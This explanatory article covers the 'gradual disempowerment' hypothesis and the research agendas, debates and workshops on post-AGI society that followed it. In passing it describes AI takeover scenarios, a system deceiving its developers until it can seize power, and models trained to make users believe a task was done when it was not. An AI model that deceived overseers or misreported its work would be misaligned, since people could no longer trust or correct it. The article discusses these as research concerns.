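# Research programmes and society-level alignment proposals after the gradual disempowerment paper, 2025–2026

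## Why aligned AI might not be enough, and the call for research

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system turning against them. The name comes from a January 2025 preprint, *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). It argued that companies, governments and makers of culture would gradually replace people with AI, because AI would do more and more of the work better or at lower cost. People would then lose the influence that their work had given them. The paper argued that this loss could become irreversible, and could plausibly end in human extinction, without anyone having planned it. By late 2026 other researchers had responded with workshops, designs for new institutions, experiments and funding programmes.

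Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Most writing on its dangers concerns either misuse, such as a cyberattack or a new biological weapon, or a system with its own aims that deceives its developers until it can seize power. Kulveit and colleagues described a route to catastrophe that requires only that machines keep becoming more competitive with people in one role after another. It involves no weapon or coup, and it does not depend on a leap in capability or on AGI arriving on a particular day.

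A common target of alignment research is intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its operator or user wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined it this way in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He later said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is misaligned if "it's not trying to do what we want it to do". The definition is deliberately narrow, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner likes them still counts as aligned. It also leaves open whether the owner's wishes are good for anyone else, and much of the disempowerment argument concerns that question.

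Structural risk is harm that comes from interactions among many actors and systems, with no single person or system at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in the Lawfare essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticised analysts for sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, because some dangers, such as AI upsetting nuclear deterrence, are neither. They recommended asking how a technology changes incentives, for example whether it creates a trade-off between private gain and public harm or makes a competition closer to winner-take-all. Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk in this sense. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control in its catalogue of catastrophic risks and classes it as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, with no single agent or defining event behind it.

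### A state that no longer lives on its citizens' work

The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. The state makes the clearest worked case.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two kinds of influence that citizens have over a state. Explicit influence comes from voting, striking and protesting. Implicit influence comes from the state's dependence on its people, who in a rich democracy staff the ministries, courts, police and army and whose work supplies much of the tax revenue. A government that wants a productive workforce has to educate people, and one that wants a willing army has to treat soldiers' families tolerably. Even a dictator needs guards and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. As David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit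 and colleagues suspected that implicit influence matters more than voting, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* uses a hammer factory to illustrate what can happen when AI enters the economy. The owner likes the staff and knows their families, but a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Customers mostly want the cheapest hammer, so the owner has to replace the staff or go out of business, even though the robots are working properly and nobody is malicious.

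When most firms have made the same choice, the tax base shifts from wages to profits. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI doubles a country's output while labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 10. Total pay drops by two thirds, and the machine owners' income grows to four and a half times what it was. If the government taxes both kinds of income at the same rate, it collects twice as much money as before, nine tenths of it from profits. A general strike would then affect only a tenth of its revenue.

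Politicians in a country that runs its economy on AI would have no new reason to harm people, but the state would lose less by neglecting them. Letting schools fail would save it money and would no longer make it poorer a generation later. Kulveit and colleagues pointed to rentier states, which live on oil or other external rents and depend less on taxing their people. Jan Kulveit told CBS News that such states tend to be authoritarian, and that states which run their economies and armies on AI could go the same way.

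The comparison with rentier states is the nearest thing to direct evidence in the case, because political scientists have studied such states for decades. The match is imperfect, though, because a government funded by oil still needs people to staff its police, whereas AI could do the policing too. This makes the precedent weaker than it first looks, and the hypothetical state worse than a rentier state.

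The next step is automating the security services. Human police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they can let a hated government fall. Automation removes that discretion. It also gives officials better surveillance, which might let them predict unrest and stop it early. Meanwhile elections continue and ministers still sign the laws, but they take advice from AI systems on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud compared this to monarchy, where kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act.

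Kulveit and colleagues thought that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, could shift the burden from one institution to another. Citizens would lose their economic hold on the state and come to depend on it for income, just as its reasons to listen to them were weakening. Duvenaud added that if state payments were people's only income, they could get ahead only by campaigning for larger payments to their own group. This would make politics more dangerous for whoever governs, and a government that found a way to quieten its citizens would have an easier time than one that did not.

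*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and safe, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### What alignment leaves open

Suppose every AI system in a country obeys its owner. The factory robots serve the shareholders, the tax software serves the treasury and the surveillance system serves the interior ministry. Every system is intent-aligned, and better alignment might speed up disempowerment, since owners hand over work more readily to systems they can trust. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that the whole arrangement of firms, offices and markets needs aligning, because it can drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully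 follows the local specification of its goals".

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions cannot be relied on to correct each other, because influence between them can run in any direction. The state can restrain companies and public opinion can restrain the state, but companies can also use their money to influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades turning its money into favourable policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people can do the same, and use the profits from each success to fund the next.

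A better reply is that aligned AI would also advise ordinary people, and could warn them that their influence was slipping and tell them how to vote. When Wiblin pressed him on this, Duvenaud called it the biggest reason for hope, but he had two doubts. First, good advice does not remove coordination problems. Everyone may see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. Video producers already know that they are making clickbait and that longer, more useful work would lose them viewers, and giving each of them an aligned assistant does not change what the market rewards. Second, ordinary people might not get such advice. Few governments would let the public have AI that was really good at organising protests against them, so officials might keep fully loyal systems for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted ones. Duvenaud said it was not at all clear whether the improved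 foresight would outweigh the strengthened incentives.

The argument gives good reason to think that intent alignment is not enough for a good outcome, but it does much less to show how likely the bad outcome is. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives no probability and reports no experiment. It reasons from incentives and draws on economic history, theories of cultural evolution and a few long-run statistics. Its only projection is a simplified model based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is roughly right, rising wages in the early years would be poor evidence that the worry was misplaced.

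### From an admission to a research agenda

"Gradual Disempowerment" states in its summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". Researchers seldom say this so plainly about a danger they consider existential. The later programmes are best read as attempts to supply all or part of such a plan.

The preprint grouped its suggestions under four aims: measuring the loss of human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening that of humans, and learning how to align whole systems of people and machines. The authors acknowledged that limits such as compulsory human oversight or a tax on AI revenue give up some of the value that AI creates, and that the more value they give up, the more companies gain by evading them. Countries that adopt strict limits may also fall behind countries that do not. The authors expected such rules to serve mostly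 as stopgaps. They did not think that more voting would be enough, since a direct democracy might be more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. They provisionally called the alignment of whole systems "ecosystem alignment" and listed disciplines that might help, including systems ecology and institutional economics. They said they lacked a compelling picture of a good outcome to work towards.

The main events since then are few enough to list:

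- January 2025: Kulveit and colleagues release the preprint.
- May 2025: On the 29th, Douglas (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment: Concrete research projects*, sets out work that he would like other people to take up.
- July 2025: The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) publishes an eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The first workshop on society after AGI takes place the same month.
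- December 2025: Researchers release a preprint on full-stack alignment, the proposal to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. A second workshop follows the first.
- May 2026: A third workshop takes place.
- October 2026: CBS News covers the hypothesis for a general audience.

ICML published the paper as a position paper, a format in which researchers argue for a view. Acceptance means reviewers found the argument worth the field's attention, which is a lower standard than confirming a prediction.

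The press had covered the preprint before the CBS News report. The Decoder's *Study warns* had summarised it for readers who follow AI, and Duvenaud had made the case himself in The Guardian, whose weekly edition of 9 May 2025 ran the piece as *Will AI make us obsolete?*. By October 2026, others were expressing similar views. CBS News quoted Jay Chooi, the head of a robotics-measurement firm, who ranked the hypothesis with engineered pandemics among his worries. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity described an expectation, mostly unspoken in the industry, that competition will push human owners and managers to give up control and that human primacy will end.

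### Checkable outputs

Wide agreement that a problem exists can be mistaken for progress on it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a project has produced a checkable output, meaning a dataset, a formal model, an experiment, a working tool or an adopted rule. Outsiders can rerun an experiment, find errors in a model, try a tool or see whether anyone follows a rule. An essay that calls for better metrics does not qualify, and a workshop qualifies only if it leads to one of these outputs. By this test, the January 2025 preprint and most of its proposed remedies only state the problem.

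The test classifies what a piece of work produces and is a poor guide to its value. A formal model can rest on bad assumptions, and a dataset can measure the wrong quantity. Conceptual work can fail the test and still be valuable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe produced no dataset, but researchers still use their category. The purpose of the test is to avoid counting another description of the danger as progress towards averting it.

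Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, and Alvin Moon, a mathematician, built a model at RAND, the American policy research organisation, of how AI could erode human agency. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux defines agency as the capacity to set and pursue one's own values and describes three ways AI could erode it. Automation can remove people from a decision altogether, AI systems can in effect become members of the group that decides, or AI can control the agenda without voting, by choosing which options people see, so that nobody knows what it left out. Other researchers can examine the model and dispute its assumptions. Boudreaux also proposes tracking trends such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide, but there will be no results to check until somebody collects the data.

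## The 2025 list of research projects

Four months after the preprint, Raymond Douglas, one of its co-authors, published a list of the work he would do if he had far more time. He posted it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many AI safety researchers read. He chose breadth over depth, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the items in ten to twenty hours each.

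Douglas, one of the paper's authors, also offered to comment on the first ten one-page proposals he received, and promised to answer even rough attempts at anything on the list. In a later edit, he said he had received seven. That count leaves out anyone who worked on a project without writing to him, and it doesn't show how many of the seven proposals led to finished work.

### The argument and its rivals

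Kulveit and colleagues had isolated their worry by holding every other AI problem fixed. Douglas wanted someone to drop that simplification and consider the problems together: misaligned AI, coups, AI that improves itself, extremely persuasive AI and faster biological research. The researcher would vary the speed and strength of each and see which remedies still helped. His example was a government that puts all advanced AI work into one national laboratory. He guessed that this would make misuse less likely and, by easing the race between developers, lower the risk of misalignment. But it might make a coup easier, leave society less hardened against AI, and weaken citizens relative to the state. The project would assess each remedy in this way under each set of assumptions. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay that by its own account lacks a tight argument, suggests that most existential risks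 involve a self-reinforcing loss of human power. If that is right, work on gradual disempowerment should also be relevant to the more familiar risks.

The preprint had drawn many objections, and Douglas picked out six as the most prominent:

- People can keep pace with AI by copying whatever strategy works for it, much as an investor keeps pace with the market by buying an index fund. Alignment researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption.
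- Aligned AI can solve the problem.
- People will have good reason to solve it anyway, so extra effort should go to other risks.
- The technology will favour defence over attack, or citizens over governments.
- Total wealth will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks.
- More democracy, and possibly less or better capitalism, would mostly be enough.

He asked for the best version of each argument, the extra assumptions it needs, the replies to it, and eventually a synthesis. The argument about wealth illustrates this. If labour's share of output falls from 60 per cent to 10, total pay still rises provided that output grows more than sixfold. The argument also assumes that land and energy prices don't rise faster than incomes, and that somebody keeps enforcing people's claims to their share. The index-fund argument depends on the same enforcement, and it applies only to people who have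 something to invest.

Douglas set aside AI successionism, the view that people should welcome AI as humanity's successor. He considered it a question about values, somewhat outside the paper's scope, and feared that follow-up work could be counterproductive because the topic might soon become a cultural battleground.

Some readers took the preprint to be mainly about competition. Douglas thought this left out several dynamics that are harder to describe. Society already contains patterns that gather influence without anyone intending it, and some would do so even without competition. Certain drugs strengthen one drive in a person and make him self-destructive without making anyone more competitive. This matters because readers who reduce the problem to competition will think that dealing with competition solves it.

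Douglas proposed two thought experiments, and a good analysis would list the parts of the problem that remain in each. In the first, everyone has an aligned AI delegate that can strike any mutually beneficial bargain at no cost. Douglas guessed that this would greatly weaken many routes to catastrophe, though not all. In the second, a single world government regulates competition everywhere. Its officials would presumably still compete among themselves by building coalitions, flattering superiors and buying votes, and someone would have to explain how such a government came to power without a huge fight.

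Douglas was then spending most of his own effort on describing a future worth aiming for, which the preprint had acknowledged it lacked. He wanted to know how far a society with AGI should protect people from their own choices, what good moral and cultural change looks like, and how people would make their preferences count. He also asked whether society could keep running at human speed for long once AGI existed. He was nearly certain that the more attractive futures would be less feasible. He started from a coherent good outcome and worked back to how the world would have to look in two or three years. He warned that his own questions took too much for granted, and that the best future might be one in which nobody ever builds AGI.

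### Property, precedents and indicators

Douglas expected foundations such as property, currency, legal rights and the norm against aggression to give way by default, and he complained that many existing models treat them as axioms. People who expect human influence to last often rely on property rights, arguing that owners will still own the machines. Douglas suggested that researchers study one foundation at a time as something that can change. They would look for times when it became unstable, explain why it is now as stable as it is, and ask what it would mean for AI systems to have it, in law or in practice. The most checkable result would be a formal model, which might make a state's willingness to enforce property rights depend on what the state gains from the owners, and trace what happens as that gain falls.

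Douglas also listed historical cases without explaining each choice, though their relevance is mostly clear. Norway, for example, exports a lot of oil and has stayed a democracy, so it is an exception to the rentier-state pattern on which the preprint relied. A useful study would work out whether Norway stayed democratic because its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry or because of how it managed the revenue. A country expecting large revenues from AI could copy Norway's management of the money, but it couldn't quickly build long-established democratic institutions.

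Douglas wanted someone to establish how power shifted in historical cases such as Company rule in India, the decline of the British aristocracy and Japan's Meiji Restoration. In India, the East India Company turned commercial strength into political power, starting as a trading firm and ending up taxing and governing much of the subcontinent with its own army. The decline of the British aristocracy is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues feared, because a ruling class lost most of its power with little bloodshed while keeping its titles. A sceptic could answer that British elites gave way peacefully because they had seen kings executed in Britain and France. On that reading, the threat of force drove the change, and the case supports the traditional picture of an AI takeover better than the gradual one. Douglas also wanted to know how the printing press, the internet and recommendation algorithms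 had each shifted power and morals. He would have welcomed good essays on these questions. Essays would fail the test of a checkable output, but the hypothesis relies so heavily on precedent that a careful history could change more minds than a model.

Douglas most wished he could work on finding indicators of gradual disempowerment himself, though he was making no effort to do so. Nobody knew which features of the world show that human influence is falling, how to measure them, or how to forecast them. The project would produce a portfolio of indicators, with some allowance for things that matter but are hard to measure. Governments are an obvious audience, but they may have their own reasons to want citizens to lose influence. Any indicator can also fail once it becomes a target. For example, if a law requires a human signature on every benefits decision, the number of human decisions stays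 high even if officials stop reading the files. Douglas needed indicators partly because he thought red tape was "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term", so it was urgent to learn which barriers are both useful and feasible. Researchers have since begun to measure some effects of AI on people's judgement and actions.

### Simulated societies and tools for coordination

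By 2025 researchers could run experiments in which hundreds of AI agents interact. Douglas wanted to use them to study culture: how ideas spread through groups of AIs, which ideas the interactions favour, and whether a group can get out of a bad arrangement that no member can improve alone. He thought much of the early value might lie in working out which experiments were worth running and making them very easy to run. Others could check the results by rerunning the simulation. The harder question is how much we can learn about real societies from simulated ones, and he gave no method for answering it.

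A related project concerned how AI systems come to act as agents. Language models learn to imitate the agents in their training text, and Douglas thought the field was still confused about how they get from there to having goals of their own. When a commenter asked for specifics, he offered several, though he said he was no expert. A model playing twenty questions will say that it has picked an object, but it may not have done so. Examining the model's internal workings could show what is going on and whether "deception" is the right word for it. He also suggested repeatedly retraining a model on conversations with users who hold fixed assumptions about AI, then measuring whether its personality shifts. The commenter doubted that the distinction between a real agent and a convincing performance mattered if one looks only at behaviour. Douglas replied that it affects prediction, because an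 inference that holds for an agent can fail for a system that only sounds like one.

Douglas was himself working on coordination tools, under the heading of differential empowerment. He expected AI to enable superhuman mediation and arbitration, provable neutrality, and ways to disclose a fact while keeping the underlying data private. For example, a company might prove that it had kept to an agreed limit on training without revealing its code. The aim was to use AI to manage society better than people can now. This was the least developed part of the list, and he said he had few specific pointers yet. A finished result would presumably be a tool that parties with opposed interests choose to use.

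### Hierarchical agency

The most ambitious item was what Douglas called civilisational alignment. It depends on hierarchical agency, the study of agents, such as firms or states, whose parts are also agents. Jan Kulveit had set out the idea in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For Kulveit, a collective counts as an agent when it is useful to predict its behaviour from beliefs and goals. Such predictions are useful for a corporation, which has a strategy and a view of its market, but not for a crowd in a shopping centre. A collective need not be a stronger agent than its members. A university tea society has a little agency, but far less than any of them.

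Douglas summarised the worry about disempowerment as a need to align civilisation while it still depends on people and before it becomes much more powerful. If we look only at civilisation as a whole, we can miss the problem, because we are the civilisation and it is hard to see how we could lose control of it. Whatever comes next may also look like its rightful heir. If we look only at individuals, the obvious remedy is to give them more power, for example by strengthening democracy. Douglas thought this was also incomplete, because it treats what individuals want as fixed. Schools, media, laws and markets shape those wants, and people can vote against their own long-term interests or for destructive changes in values.

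So alignment has to run in both directions. A civilisation should serve its people, and its people need the habits and values that keep it working. Douglas knew that the second half might suggest totalitarian brainwashing. He argued that healthy democracies have constitutions, representatives and law enforcement, and also citizens who want those things. A court can rule against a president, but the ruling has force only if enough officials and voters think that presidents should obey courts. He hoped for a "friendly Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, that is "neither too strong, nor absent". A state that is too strong can remake its citizens' wishes to suit itself, while without any state nothing restrains the conflicts among them.

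Both men wanted a mathematical theory of such arrangements. Kulveit gave three requirements:

- Objects at every level must be of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, since a contract is not an agent.
- The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.
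- Its objects must represent intentions, such as goals and beliefs.

Existing tools meet some of these requirements. Game theory handles goals well, but usually treats a player and a coalition as different kinds of thing. Kulveit saw more promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action in terms of beliefs and allows influence both up and down a hierarchy. He compared the current state of the subject to the time before game theory, when knowledge of conflict was scattered across military manuals, gambling and ethics. Ideally, a theory of the subject could define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

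A commenter on his post proposed a toy model to show what such a theory has to settle. Two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. We can attribute intent to a choice if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. If both players flip, each may be trying to win a game of matching pennies against an opponent who would exploit any predictable choice, so each has intent. But if we treat the pair as one agent that picks both moves and cares only about how the coins land, a random mix of outcomes can never be better for it than the best single outcome. No goal would then make flipping the single best option, so the pair doesn't count as an agent even though each player does. If both choose heads, the pair can count as an agent as well.

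Douglas wanted a theory that could handle much harder cases, and one of his tests was to explain why the US Constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power. He did not justify this choice at length, but it makes sense. Congress, the president, the courts and the states are all agents that seek influence inside a larger agent, and one might expect whichever gets ahead to use its lead to gain more until it holds all the power. A good theory would identify what prevents this, such as the formal division of powers, the ambitions of the other branches or citizens' loyalty to the system. It could then predict whether that safeguard would survive if AI did the officials' work and the state no longer needed its citizens. The premise is disputable, since the federal government and the presidency are far more powerful than they were in 1789, so a theory would first have to define how much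 centralisation counts as failure.

Douglas's best guess was that people would have to wait for aligned early AGIs to solve the problem. He thought it worth trying to solve sooner, but warned that success might destabilise society and set off a scramble for power. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, also proposed letting aligned AI advisers study the subject as needed. *The Intelligence Curse* argues for keeping people economically relevant, and one of its co-authors replied to Greenblatt that AI trained to improve measurable scores might not do real work on questions that have no score. Few people are working on the problem in the meantime. *Aligning what?*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that this kind of work has the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff, and lists Richard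 Ngo's *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* among its outputs. The hierarchical view has also shaped Kulveit's opinion of other remedies. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, doubted that giving everyone a personal AI would be enough, because states and corporations are agents too.

### Does complementarity buy time?

Douglas's last item was complementarity, which means designing AI so that a person with AI does better than AI alone. He thought developers were aiming at agents that replace people, and proposed benchmarks that score a person and a model together, to give companies a reason to improve the combination. He wanted interfaces like Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, for more kinds of work, and more research on how using AI changes people. He saw training as an obstacle, because it is easier to train a model to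 make users think it did what they wanted than to ask a question at the right moment, and tests with real users are expensive.

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, did not see why this would help, since full automation would presumably still arrive quickly. He thought that at best it would delay full automation a little or let people get more out of AI in the meantime, and he found the reasons for wanting either weak.

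Douglas agreed that full automation was the likely default, but gave four reasons for doing the work. First, there is probably a period when AI is more capable than a person but a person with AI is more capable still. He considered this period crucial for doing useful things, and complementary tools might make it start earlier and end later. Second, good alternatives might draw investment away from drop-in replacements for workers, which he thought companies were building partly because they are an easy goal to name. Third, more work would produce a larger record of healthy interactions between people and AI, which might help make later systems friendlier. Fourth, it would direct attention to how AI affects its users. He guessed that companies might not care enough to build a test of how emotionally healthy or toxic a model is, but would take easy steps to score well on one.

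Greenblatt disputed the first two reasons. He argued that the best way to make AI more useful to people is generally to make it more capable, which also makes it better at replacing them. Money spent on helping workers would therefore speed up what it was meant to delay, and he expected any slowing effect to be marginal. Even a large boost to workers would leave most of the forces behind disempowerment in place if AI companies kept control and the benefits did not spread widely. In his own post, he added that the economy already rewards this work heavily and that Cursor was not a positive development for these concerns. He accepted the third and fourth reasons in principle but thought them weak. He also conceded that he could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims, so he might be missing something.

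Douglas granted that boosting people's work with AI makes the problem worse in some ways, but he thought it was probably necessary for any solution. He said Greenblatt might be right about whether it would slow automation.

Another commenter argued that replacing people is worth more than assisting them. For example, a lender may want to approve mortgages instantly. If most applications contain some oddity that a person has to check, software that does nine tenths of the work still can't give an instant answer, and most of the benefit comes only when the last tenth is automated. This gives companies a strong reason to automate the rest. It also suggests that workers could keep much of their bargaining power until late and then lose it quickly, so Douglas's window would stay open for longer than Greenblatt's argument implies but close with little warning.

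Under Greenblatt's post, the co-author of *The Intelligence Curse* argued that the disagreement was about how much the direction of AI depends on people's choices. He thought the race towards autonomous AGI was closer to 50 per cent than 5 per cent a product of culture and history, and pointed out that computers might have much worse interfaces if Steve Jobs had never lived. A commenter replied that automation holds more than 99 per cent of the value, so no rival design could compete for long, and agreed that this was probably the crux. Neither side had data on it. Greenblatt had the stronger argument about delaying automation, since Douglas could not say why better tools for people would not also be better replacements for them. Douglas's case for studying how AI affects its users holds whether or not anyone can slow automation down.

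## The three workshops on society after AGI

In the summer of 2025, Douglas and three co-authors from the preprint took the search for a good outcome to the first of three workshops, framing it as a search for post-AGI equilibria. These are states of society after AGI that persist because no actor able to upset them gains by doing so. Suppose a country taxes its AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. This is an equilibrium only if the companies can't do better by moving abroad and no less generous neighbour can spend the money it saves on an army and take over the country.

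### Vancouver, July 2025

The first workshop took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, during ICML, the conference that published the short version of the preprint. The organisers were Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre that studies technology and society, supported the event. The institute's article *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a "highly curated" group from universities, companies, government and philanthropy, but gives no attendance figure.

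In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers said they wanted to learn what roles people could play after AGI and "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". They hoped to draw on political theory, economics, history, hierarchical agency and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. They planned to discuss whether aligning individual AIs to individual people could be enough to solve global coordination problems, and whether harsh competition for resources must squeeze out values that bring no advantage. They called these questions empirical, though hardly anyone had data on them. They also asked what evidence could show which path the world was on.

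Thirteen people spoke. The keynotes, by Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy and by Richard Ngo, last 29 and 23 minutes on video. Ten of the other eleven talks last between five and eight minutes, which leaves little time to defend a position. The organisers had also announced Emmett Shear of the AI company Softmax and Rif Saurous of Google, but Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, posted the following month, does not list either as a speaker.

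Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition with agents that only want to replicate. He gave a longer version of the talk in San Francisco the same month and published it as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly, and Liam Patell of the research group GovAI responded immediately with his own model. Their exchange was the closest the day came to a dispute that mathematics or history could settle, though Schaeffer, who was in the audience, could not tell whether the talk on welfare erosion was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong".

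Ngo expected future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, so he proposed "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parent and child, as a good form of inequality. Someone in the audience asked how to get the love and care started. Ngo replied that an earlier version of the idea, an aristocracy, had counted only the wishes of the more capable agents, and that fitting modern egalitarianism into it would take a lot of work. The analogy is weak here because parents evolved to care for their children, and children grow up, whereas people would stay weaker than the AI systems permanently.

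Several of the short talks dealt with institutions:

- Fazl Barez of Oxford discussed which capabilities strengthen states against citizens. He named four politically dangerous features of AI: it takes in huge amounts of data, nobody can inspect its reasoning, it decides without a person involved, and it acts too fast for democratic oversight.
- Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on the economic disruption that AI could bring, sorted possible futures by whether AI assists or replaces workers and by how widely people can get access to it. She planned to have forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus estimate how likely each one is.
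- Beatrice Erkers of the Existential Hope project compared a future in which governments and companies agree to limit autonomous AI with one that relies on decentralised technology.
- Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, treated corporations as an earlier attempt at alignment, since lawmakers have long tried to make them serve the public good. The audience suggested studying how companies drift away from their shareholders' interests and what people have tried in response. The record is long, but it may make the problem look easier than it is, because shareholders mostly want the same thing and the public does not.

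Stephen Casper of MIT spoke on how to live with very capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Ryan Lowe, Aviv Ovadya and Tianyi Qiu covered work already under way: full-stack alignment, democratic institutions that use AI delegates, and experiments on how language models' output feeds back into human culture.

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Transluce, made the most concrete proposal. He wanted to flood the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that later language models trained on that text would pick up those values by default. Duvenaud compared this to reading moral fables to children. Researchers could test the idea by training two models, one with the added text and one without, and comparing their behaviour. But the proposal addresses the character of AI systems, and "Gradual Disempowerment" had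 argued that well-behaved systems would not be enough.

The organisers posted the talks as videos, which count for little as checkable output. The talks based on data or a model reported work that their speakers had begun elsewhere.

### Duvenaud's verdict

Duvenaud ended the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* with his view that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He did not think humanity was obviously doomed, but the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". That plan relied on one of the axioms that Douglas had asked researchers to question two months earlier.

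Duvenaud had hoped the workshop would make more people realise that there was no plan, but he worried it would make it look as if experts were calmly handling the situation. He saw no easy way out, because he thought a conference on the theme "there is no plan, should we freak out more?" would be unproductive and attract little attention. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's write-up quoted both the hope and the worry but left out the line about property rights, and it closed by praising the value of bringing experts into one conversation. Anyone who read only the write-up could easily have got the impression Duvenaud feared.

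He also wished the organisers had pushed speakers to state more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He thought experts speculate too little, perhaps because it looks amateurish, and that precise guesses would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the subject was. He found historical parallels useful because they get people to think concretely about the future.

### San Diego, December 2025

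For the second workshop, the organisers dropped the word "equilibria" from the title and divided the subject by field. Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, invited people from machine learning, political science, mechanism design, macroeconomics and history to San Diego on 3 December. Casper and Maria Kostylew had joined Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit as organisers. The workshop was free but by invitation only, and included time for breakout discussions and one-to-one conversations. It overlapped with the first day of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but was separate from it.

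The economic theme covered how to redistribute economic power in a way that is politically stable. The culture theme covered what happens when AI companions and AI art become more compelling than human ones, and when AIs develop a culture of their own. The governance theme covered how to keep people involved once the machine alternative is cheaper and better. The organisers asked participants to assume that AI would eventually be transformative and that people would be able to control or align it. The preprint had made the same simplification, and in May Douglas had wanted someone to drop it. Some participants rejected it because they thought alignment was so hard that the real lesson was to halt AGI.

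In August Duvenaud listed twelve speakers, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, posted in October, listed nine and included neither Tegmark nor Cotra. Three of the nine certainly contributed. The economist Anton Korinek and Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra have published transcripts, and Douglas credited Yelizarova with one of the day's lessons. The other six announced speakers were Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon, Anders Sandberg, Ivan Vendrov and Deger Turan, the head of Metaculus and a co-author of the preprint. Of the advertised titles, Turan's "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control" was the closest to the preprint's subject.

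In January 2026 the organisers began posting recordings of the talks, starting with Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and planned to release the rest over the following weeks. Beren Millidge's talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), argues that competition among many AIs could itself produce cooperative values like ours.

Korinek explained why people became economically valuable. For most of history, land was the scarce input. One more farm worker grew roughly what he ate, so workers were dispensable and the lords who held the land had the power. After the Industrial Revolution, machines and technology grew faster than the population, which made workers scarce, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. AI could end that scarcity, because adding labour would only mean adding a server or a robot. Once a machine can do a job, competition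 pushes the wage towards the cost of the machine. This link between scarcity and economic value gives an economic basis to the preprint's claim about people being needed.

Korinek also showed the wage simulation that the preprint had drawn on. In this version, wages collapse when machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. He warned that this was one simulation with particular parameter values, meant only to show that a sudden reversal is possible. He added that between 10 and 20 per cent of the economy is purely cognitive, so AI limited to desk work would not by itself make growth take off dramatically, although it would draw a great deal of investment into automating physical work.

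Korinek also corrected some of the ways technologists talk. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that the price of everything could halve every two years. Korinek said economists would describe the same change as output doubling every two years, or growth of about 41 per cent a year. Falling prices are a poor measure of living standards, which depend on income relative to prices. If AI makes software almost free while data centres push up the price of land and power, a household that spends most of its income on rent and heating can get poorer during a boom.

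### What a global basic income would cost

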